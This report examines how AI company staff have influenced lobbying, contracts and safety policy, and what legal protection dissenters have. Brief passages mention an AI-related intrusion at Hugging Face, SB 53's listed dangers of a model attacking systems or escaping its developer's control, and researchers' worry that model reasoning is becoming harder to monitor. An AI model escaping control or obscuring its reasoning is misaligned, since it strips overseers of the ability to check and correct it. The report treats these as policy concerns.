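Protesters can reply that refusing to supply a government is different from giving it orders. Amodei accepts that the military makes operational decisions, and says his two exclusions concerned broad areas of use (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The government can also legally compel companies under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. Officials were considering using it before the blacklisting. Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, called it incoherent to threaten a company with both the Act and a supply chain label. If officials think a product is essential, they can use the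 Act and defend that choice in court.

"Lawful" also covers more than many people would expect. The Pentagon says mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But legal experts told Nolan that agencies may buy personal data from brokers and use AI to combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life. Anthropic had offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified intelligence in return for a binding promise not to use it on such commercial data about Americans, and the Pentagon refused. Voters also have trouble judging agreements they can't read. According to the Oxford analysis, OpenAI negotiated its safeguards in private, without oversight by Congress.

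The democratic objection is strongest when the military has no substitute for a company's model. In February 2026 Claude was the only advanced model on classified networks, and an official admitted that replacing it quickly would be difficult. Withdrawing it without warning could have endangered people who relied on it. Anthropic instead stated its limits during contract talks, and the Pentagon found other suppliers within months, so the company's refusal was hardly a veto. The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted all the leading companies to refuse together. If they had succeeded, the government would have had few good alternatives, and the objection would have been much harder to answer.

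## Have staff changed what their companies lobby for, and should they?

Staff probably helped to change OpenAI's lobbying in 2026, although political pressure was moving the company the same way. They also helped persuade its president not to give a second $25 million to a group that opposes strict AI rules. A 2024 staff letter supporting a Californian safety bill didn't change the opposing companies' positions or the governor's decision.

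### The letter on SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the most costly and powerful AI tools test whether the tools could enable attacks on public infrastructure, according to The Markup (2024). It would also have protected employees who spoke up about risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged the bill good on balance.

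On 9 September 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published a letter supporting the bill. Both houses had passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom had three weeks to sign or veto it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports around 120 signatories. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for these risks.

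Many of the signers weren't defying their employers. Chris Olah, for instance, co-founded Anthropic, which had come to favor the bill. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113 names on the first day and cites a newspaper's count that 37 of them worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. A few more may have signed anonymously.

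Newsom vetoed the bill (AI Now Institute, *Fearing AI will take their jobs, California workers plan a long battle*, 2025). The letter probably came too late to change the companies' positions, since they had already spent months arguing against the bill. There is little sign that it changed OpenAI's position later, either. In August 2025 the company was still asking California to avoid rules that duplicated federal or European Union rules (OpenAI, 2025). Wiener tried again that year with SB 53, which became law.

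### Brockman's donations

The next dispute was about an executive's own money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. It launched in August 2025, aiming to repeat the success of a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped unseat a sceptical senator (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million and pledged another $25 million for 2026. They also gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting President Trump. Brockman's largest earlier political donation was $5,400, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which relays a February 2026 interview. He said he wanted to help politicians who supported AI despite its unpopularity. Some of his staff already thought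 the donations were larger than OpenAI's business interests required.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which employees confronted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. They wanted the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June OpenAI stated that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for staff that day.

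Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he had no plans to donate more "at this time". The message became public on 30 September, when The New York Times published it. Stan (2026) reports these events in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* and adds that the second payment had been due in the first quarter of the year.

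OpenAI employees did not found the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supporting AI regulation that some accounts link to his decision. According to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026), two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, are behind it, with money from tech workers, unions and parents. It launched on 18 June, a week after Brockman's message.

OpenAI staff began donating soon afterwards. Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp* reports gifts from seven current employees and one former employee. The largest was $200,000 from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who had worked for four years on reducing the harm AI might do to society.

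### What made him stop?

Brockman's message is good evidence that staff mattered, because he cited their distraction as a reason. Staff had also warned that the donations could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), which summarises Lovely's reporting. The warning was believable because elite researchers are scarce.

But he had missed the first-quarter deadline before the May meeting. A public campaign was already urging people to cancel ChatGPT over his support for Trump, and he had said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, which is plausible, although the Alliance launched too late to have contributed. Staff may have led him to decide against making a payment that was already late.

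The concession was also cheap, because Brockman kept $25 million, whereas a company that delays a model loses revenue. He didn't rule out giving again, and Leading the Future could still spend the first donation. In October the group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Source |
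|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Reuters |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and its founders | Leading the Future | $50 million | Reuters |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that override state AI rules | at least $40 million | Reuters |
| A group of OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | more than $200,000 | Stan |

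Spending on this scale does not always achieve its aim. In a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Groups that favoured regulation spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Fortune (2026) reports that the winner then promised to pursue the same AI policies. Brockman's missing $25 million may therefore have mattered more to OpenAI's staff than to the elections.

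### OpenAI changes sides on state bills

OpenAI's support for state regulation may reflect pressure from staff, what the company has seen in its own technology, or a wish to shape rules it expected to face anyway. The history of one of its endorsements, in Illinois, helps to tell these explanations apart.

In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees expressed disappointment, and within weeks OpenAI had dropped its support for the bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, according to Transformer. The timing doesn't prove that staff caused the switch, but OpenAI did what they were asking, even though a liability shield could have saved it a great deal of money.

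OpenAI's explanation, that its models were improving quickly, doesn't fit this switch well. Rapid improvement is a good reason to become gradually more favourable to regulation, but it doesn't explain why the company backed a liability shield and then, a few weeks later, a much stricter bill. The Hugging Face intrusion in July seems to have come after the switch, so it better explains what happened in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised continued support for state bills until Congress acted.

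More evidence supports the idea that OpenAI wanted to shape rules it could not avoid. Lehane described the company's approach as "reverse federalism", in which SB 315, the RAISE Act and SB 53 would set the standard for a federal law. OpenAI had objected to conflicting requirements in 2025, and in 2026 it still sought a common standard, but a stricter one. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Axios, 2026) also describes three new hires who specialize in state policy, with ties to both parties.

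The super PAC Leading the Future and its affiliate Build American AI changed their positions at about the same time. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it passed, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the bill's sponsor. Neither group has researchers who could leave for Anthropic, so at first sight their change suggests that the politics had shifted for everyone.

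But they may have been following OpenAI. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his funders and that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company provided money. If Leamer was right about OpenAI's influence, complaints from its staff could have affected the super PAC too.

Andreessen Horowitz faced the same politics without a staff of AI researchers to satisfy, and a group it backs opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. This suggests that political pressure alone did not make the Illinois endorsement inevitable, although a venture capital firm has different interests from a company that builds models. Staff probably made OpenAI's switch in Illinois happen sooner, and may have made it possible. The case for their influence on the company's later positions is weaker, because by then the Hugging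 Face intrusion had given executives plenty of reasons of their own.

### The case for staff influence

The argument that employees should try to change their company's lobbying has three main premises:

1. Staff learn about the risks of AI systems before legislators do.
2. They share responsibility for what they help to build.
3. People who know about a danger and share responsibility for it should press their company to support rules that would reduce it.

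The first premise is largely true of how models behave, since staff run the tests and read the results. But knowing how to test a model does not make someone good at writing laws. Even leading researchers disagreed over SB 1047: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. The best reply is that staff don't have to write the law. Legislators can consult economists and lawyers, but staff may be their only way to learn that a company's public account of its models leaves out something important.

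Cerón Uribe appealed to the second premise when he told WIRED that, without rules to hold companies accountable, "all that research will have gone to waste". *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) similarly says that the former employees who wrote it had joined OpenAI to make its powerful systems safe. A critic could accept this and still argue that responsibility gives employees a reason to refuse the work or leave, but no right to speak for the company. But leaving would end their part in the work without changing the lobbying.

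The third premise is the hardest to defend because "press" can mean either giving executives information and arguments or threatening to leave. Executives who change position because of an argument have presumably learned something, while those who give in to a threat have learned mainly that the employees making it are hard to replace. If OpenAI's accountants had felt just as strongly about the Illinois bill, and been just as right, they would probably have had less influence.

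But employers also use more than argument when they lobby. Brockman's $25 million was no evidence that his views on regulation were correct. If staff gave up their leverage and executives kept theirs, the company's position would depend even more on a few rich people.

### The case against it

Neither OpenAI's researchers nor executives like Brockman and Lehane are elected, so the dispute is about which of them should choose what the company asks elected officials to do. Those officials still decide, as Newsom did when he vetoed a bill that staff supported. Some officials also want companies to do more than the law requires. According to a California State Senate press release, Wiener, Bores and an Illinois legislator called on AI developers to agree among themselves on limits to the pace of development, with independent checks.

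A stronger version of the objection is that staff influence is secret. Federal election records show that the Brockmans gave $25 million, but there is no record of which employees complained about the Illinois bill or what they threatened, so voters can't judge their influence. Staff could meet much of this criticism by arguing in public, as the SB 1047 signers did, but many would risk their jobs.

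Employees also hold shares, so they may favour rules that help their employer. Suppose a law required every developer to pay for a $5 million audit. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. Staff at the large company might sincerely believe in audits and still profit if the start-up closed. In the Illinois case, there is good reason to doubt that staff were protecting their shares, because they opposed a liability shield that could have protected the shares' value. It would be reasonable to give less weight to staff support for a rule that mainly burdens competitors.

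The activists may not speak for their colleagues. The Guardrails Alliance has seven current donors at OpenAI, which employed roughly 4,000 people in 2025. Transformer's list of political donations by OpenAI employees includes 19 contributions to Wiener's congressional campaign and 18 to Bores's, worth about $103,000 in all, and some people gave to both. OpenAI could also employ a few hundred people who quietly support Leading the Future.

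The small number of donors doesn't show what other staff think, since most people never give to a super PAC. About a tenth of OpenAI's workforce signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence than either figure, and executives who doubt that the activists are representative could easily commission one. A staff survey would still not show what the public wants. Supporters of SB 1047 claimed that 77% of Californian voters backed it, but poll results on an unfamiliar bill depend heavily on how the pollster describes it.

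Some officials made a more practical complaint to Curi, that AI companies oppose proposals at one point and support them at another. A source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. Such reversals are a real problem, because a legislator who gives up part of a bill to win a company's support needs to know that the company will still support it at the final vote. If staff can reopen the bargain, the legislator has less reason to make one.

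A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. Executives had also created some of the confusion. Brockman signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump while Leading the Future, a group he had funded and Lehane had helped set up as an adviser, campaigned against restrictions on AI. Before June, a congressional aide could reasonably have wondered whether the group spoke for OpenAI. The statement issued after staff complained made the answer clear, though it omitted Lehane's role in creating the group. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, was pleased that he and his colleagues could now show the statement to congressional staff.

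## What happens to staff who dissent, and what does the law protect?

AI companies have dismissed several employees who had criticised them, usually giving another reason, such as mishandling confidential information. Outsiders can rarely tell who is right. US law protects staff who complain together about their working conditions or who report certain violations and dangers, but a company can usually dismiss someone for opposing a lawful product.

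### Two departures from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with several colleagues about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and their tendency to repeat prejudices from the text they learn from. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked to know who had objected and why, and said that if Google refused her conditions, they could agree on a date for her to leave. She also wrote to an internal group for women, criticising the company's diversity efforts.

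Google answered in December that it accepted Gebru's resignation immediately, and said her message to the group was not acceptable behavior for a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work and that its authors had submitted it for review too late.

Almost 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at Google, but Gebru did not return. Two months later Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google treated Gebru.

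### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also pressured people who had already resigned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). He has said this was about 85% of his family's wealth.

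When the news site Vox exposed the agreements, Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat to vested shares and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and his signature. OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their shares and released most of them from the promise. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could have silenced people for years by frightening them into signing.

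Kokotajlo was one of the 13 current and former employees who published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" the following month. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
2. Current and former employees should have an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
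3. Staff should be free to discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The first request targeted a practice that OpenAI had just dropped. In reply to the letter, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline, which met part of the second request. The fourth request is much harder for any company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed and which secrets the public needed to know.

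### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak had studied monitorability, dealt with METR over the Hugging Face intrusion and co-written the company's safety strategy. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had tested models for misbehaviour and worked on agreements between companies. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI to work on safety cases.

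On 1 September, The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, describes what followed. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had been using the encrypted app Signal, with messages set to disappear, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

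METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak had a good reason to be in touch with him. Greenblatt had also written a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Balesni was working on a similar one. But according to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny giving confidential information to The Information.

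Each of them has described the reason OpenAI gave. Korbak's and Balesni's accounts appear in The Indian Express (2026). The answers come mainly from the letter that Korbak and colleagues published on 8 October.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
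| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | Senior people supported the work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI has said much less about individuals. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October its research leaders added that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*,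 that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself.

The two sides agree that some of the researchers talked to Greenblatt on Signal, that Wang could read an executive's email, and that all three had openly raised concerns about safety, for which OpenAI's leaders thanked them. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a clear rule and why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak believes it was because of his warnings about monitorability. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni's view that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests".

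Nobody outside OpenAI can judge the further breach, because the company has not said what it was. In their letter, the researchers mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at the company ever raised it with them. OpenAI has some good reasons not to discuss the breach publicly, including the researchers' privacy and the risk of revealing the secrets it wants to protect. The three researchers say it has also refused to tell them in writing what they had done, which those reasons don't explain.

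Even a proven breach would not establish OpenAI's motive. Safety researchers who work with outsiders send many messages and documents, so a company that wanted to get rid of one could probably find a real violation. But their frequent contact with outsiders also makes them more likely to reveal something they shouldn't. The best evidence of motive would be how OpenAI treated employees who had used Signal in the same way without criticising the company. It questioned other people in the same investigation, but it has not said what it found or whether it punished them.

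The researchers ended their letter by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, avoid making its models' reasoning harder to monitor, and support open discussion between its staff and outside safety groups, with clear rules on how staff may work with those groups. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to drop METR, but the company took METR on as one of its assessors the following month. Apollo's list of approved employees also gave staff a clearer rule, though it fell well short of the open discussion the letter had asked for. By early December, OpenAI had not publicly explained the dismissals more fully, and no independent finding on them had been made public.

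### Is it a joint complaint about working conditions?

In most of the United States, an employer can fire someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or for no reason. An employee fired for dissent therefore has to find a law that protects the specific thing they did.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects concerted activity, which is joint action by employees over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore. The law can also protect one employee who speaks for colleagues, but usually not one who pursues a private grievance.

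The Act protects staff much less when they complain about what their company sells. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, dismiss technicians for disloyalty. During a dispute over a new contract, the technicians had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes and didn't mention the dispute.

Employees can also lose legal protection when they act out of concern for the public. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, found that it did not protect nursing home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were worried about the residents rather than their own conditions. AI safety researchers often have similar motives. They have a stronger claim if they can truthfully say that the problem also affects their work, for example because the company expects them to approve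 models they have had no time to test. The president appoints the Board's members, and a later Board could decide such cases differently.

An employee who qualifies has six months to file a charge. The Board can order the company to give the employee their job back with lost pay, but it can't impose a fine, so it may not deter a wealthy company much.

### Does the employee supervise anyone?

The Act excludes supervisors, meaning anyone who can use independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline or reward other employees, or assign them work, and anyone whose recommendations on these matters significantly influence the decision. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy, even if nobody reports to them.

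Whether someone counts as a supervisor depends on their authority over colleagues, not their job title. Wang co-led a programme at OpenAI, but she would count as a supervisor only if she had that kind of authority. Gebru managed a team, so she probably could not have relied on the Act.

This rule removes protection from many of the people with the most leverage. A senior researcher whose departure would cost the company $100 million may well run a team. If so, the company can legally fire them for signing a petition that a junior colleague can sign safely.

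### Does it report a violation or a catastrophic danger?

Whistleblower laws, by contrast, usually protect one person acting alone and can cover supervisors too. California's general whistleblower law bars a company from retaliating against an employee who tells a government agency, or someone with authority over them at work, about something they reasonably believe is illegal.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects staff at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they only tell their manager. It has long covered Google's parent company and now covers Anthropic. A company that told investors it had tested a model thoroughly when it hadn't might be deceiving its shareholders, so an employee who reported this could be protected. A general warning about the model would not bring this protection. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections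 For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a related example, "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do. US regulators have settled cases against two investment advisers over this.

None of these laws helps much with a danger that is still legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes part of the way. It protects certain employees of companies that develop the largest models if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

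- a model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon;
- a model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model escapes the control of its developer or user.

An employee can also report that the company has broken SB 53, for example by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Reports to journalists or independent evaluators do not qualify.

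The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. A safety tester who finds that a model can help design a virus is protected, but an engineer on the advertising team who sees the same result may not be.

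Korbak and Balesni probably belonged to the group SB 53 protects, and both had raised concerns with people above them. If they sued, they would first need to show that those concerns met the law's definition of danger. This may be difficult, because a company can lose the ability to read a model's reasoning without anyone being able to say what disaster will follow. They would then have to show that their warnings contributed to their dismissal. If they did both, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, and simply saying that it had found a breach of trust would no longer be enough.

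### Does European law apply?

In most European countries, an employer needs a fair reason to dismiss anyone. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that fails to deal with a danger may therefore be breaking the law in France even if the same failure would be legal in Texas.

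The directive also gives some protection to people who go public. They normally have to report to the authorities first and wait about three months for a proper response, but they don't have to wait if the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the fourth request of the "Right to Warn" letter.

OpenAI and Anthropic employees in Dublin can benefit from this, while colleagues in San Francisco who raise the same concern will probably have to rely on US law. Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but British law protects people who report a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. New York similarly protects employees who tell a manager or public body about a substantial and specific danger to the public.

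### Would the federal bill close the gap?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give staff in every state some of this protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block. Legal 500 reports it was still pending on 5 November.

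The bill covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. It would protect reports that a company had broken federal AI law, left its technology open to theft, or failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The last of these would cover some dangers that are still legal. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. If the company retaliated, they could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

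Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from going to the government, and says 22 groups have written in support of the bill. A larger House package, H.R. 8516, also includes whistleblower support, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

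Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Starting again may not hurt the bill's chances much, because three of its original sponsors are Democrats.

### Three complaints

Suppose 40 members of a safety team in California sign a petition for more staff, saying they work 70 hours a week and still can't finish their tests before each release. This is a joint complaint about working conditions, so the labour Act should protect the signers. If six of them are supervisors, it protects only the other 34. Signers of a petition that mentioned only the danger to the public would have a weaker claim to protection.

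At another company, four engineers circulate a plan to stop work on an AI companion for lonely people and build a medical assistant instead. They are acting together, but they want to change the product, not their working conditions. The companion is legal, and nobody thinks it could kill 50 people in one incident, so the company can probably dismiss all four. Their case would be stronger if they had written the plan to prevent redundancies, as the Lucas stewards did, since losing a job clearly affects working conditions. Even then, the Act would protect them only from retaliation for making the proposal, and the company could still reject it.

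In the third case, a safety tester finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with a biological weapon. She thinks her managers are ignoring this, so she sends her results to an outside evaluator without permission. SB 53 probably covers both her job and the danger, but it doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators. If she had sent the results to the attorney general, the company could not legally have punished her for it.

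| Question | Petition over safety staffing | Rival product plan | Test results sent to an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint complaint about working conditions? | Yes | Probably not, unless it concerns job losses | No |
| Supervisors excluded? | Yes, six of the 40 | Doesn't matter if the answer above is no | No, SB 53 can cover them |
| Legal violation or danger under SB 53? | Not by itself | No | Probably, but the wrong recipient |
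| Covered by EU law if they work there? | Only if it reports a breach | No | Perhaps, if she reports to an authority |
| Likely protection in California | Good for most signers | Very little | Very little, but good if she tells the attorney general |

US law does little to protect ordinary disagreement about a product. An employee who is dismissed for saying a product is harmful can have no legal claim, even if they are right. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible for anyone in her position to prove retaliation. Even if she could prove that OpenAI dismissed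 her for objecting to the adult mode, she would still have to show that the product was illegal or that some other law protected her objection.

California gives more protection to dissent expressed through political activity. Employers there may not control their staff's political activities or threaten to fire people over them, which should help employees who donate to a super PAC or publicly support a bill.

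### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to control what staff share. A competitor that learned how Astra works might avoid months of failed experiments. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that let employees discuss designs freely could lose the right to sue a rival who copied them.

Foreign spies are another concern. In September 2026 two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insiders stealing models. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon about the most serious threats within 72 hours. Some test results are themselves dangerous, because a report on how a model helps make a weapon may help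 someone make one.

These reasons apply more strongly to some kinds of information than to others. An employee who warns that a new model's reasoning is harder to monitor doesn't have to explain the design that caused it. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which excludes model architecture, roughly follows this principle. OpenAI had a similar worry about METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to make sure that outsiders couldn't see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak thought METR would get too little access.

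Both sides also have a fair point about disappearing messages. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they limit the damage if someone steals a phone. But once the messages are deleted, a company that suspects a leak can't use them to clear an employee. Requiring staff to use a recorded channel for all technical discussions with evaluators would help both sides, provided the company put the rule in writing before it started dismissing people.

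### Can staff trust an internal channel?

Internal channels let staff raise alarms without spreading secrets. SB 53 requires large AI developers to have one that accepts anonymous reports. The company must send the employee who made a report monthly updates on its response, and must inform its officers and directors at least every quarter.

Anonymous reporting to the directors will help when they don't know about a problem and would want to fix it. It does less for an employee who fears reprisal, because anonymity offers little protection when few people know the relevant facts. If only five researchers have seen a test result, managers who read an anonymous complaint about it can narrow the author down to those five without investigating.

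Internal channels also can't help much when the dispute is with the people at the top. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers, and denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. He says the stated reason was a pretext. Korbak and Balesni had also raised their worries internally, in Balesni's case with a board member and a senior executive. If OpenAI is telling the truth, none of these people lost their jobs for using the proper channels. But their colleagues have to decide whether to speak up without being able to verify that.

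Small changes in the perceived risk of dismissal can matter a great deal. For someone with $2 million in unvested shares who sees a 1% chance of being dismissed, the expected cost is $20,000. If three unexplained dismissals raise that perceived chance to 5%, the expected cost rises to $100,000, even if management does not intend to punish critics. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. No published survey shows how common this fear is.

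In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) argues that statements can't restore trust, because OpenAI would say it welcomed criticism whether or not it did. He thinks the company has to make sacrifices that show it does. He also notes that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse. OpenAI's lawyers may have concluded from that case that explaining less is safer.

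An independent review would be more convincing, and it would not require OpenAI to publish any secrets. The three researchers addressed their letter to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, among others. That committee could hire an outside lawyer to read the investigation file, interview the researchers and check how OpenAI had treated other staff who used Signal. The lawyer could then publish a conclusion without the evidence. Employees would still have to trust a reviewer chosen by OpenAI's own directors, but they would have more information than two contradictory statements provide.

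## Should concerned staff resign, stay or organise?

Worried employees at AI companies can resign and explain why in public, stay and try to make the work safer, or organise with colleagues and bargain. Resignations have drawn a lot of attention to the dangers of AI, but it is hard to find a company decision that a resignation changed. Organising looks more powerful in theory, though nobody has tried it at an AI company on the scale its supporters want.

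### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his claim that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He asked researchers across the industry to call for different conditions, and suggested that rivals might have to agree on a pace or temporarily ban some kinds of progress.

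The post had more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. It helped that Coxon had little to gain. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and its staff must stay for six before any of their shares vest. He still owned shares in OpenAI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, Coxon had pledged by 19 November to donate his equity.

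Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He worried about the industry's direction and thought the pressure to move fast could lead teams to skip steps. Anthropic therefore had no particular decision to reverse. But it could not easily dismiss his concerns, because Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

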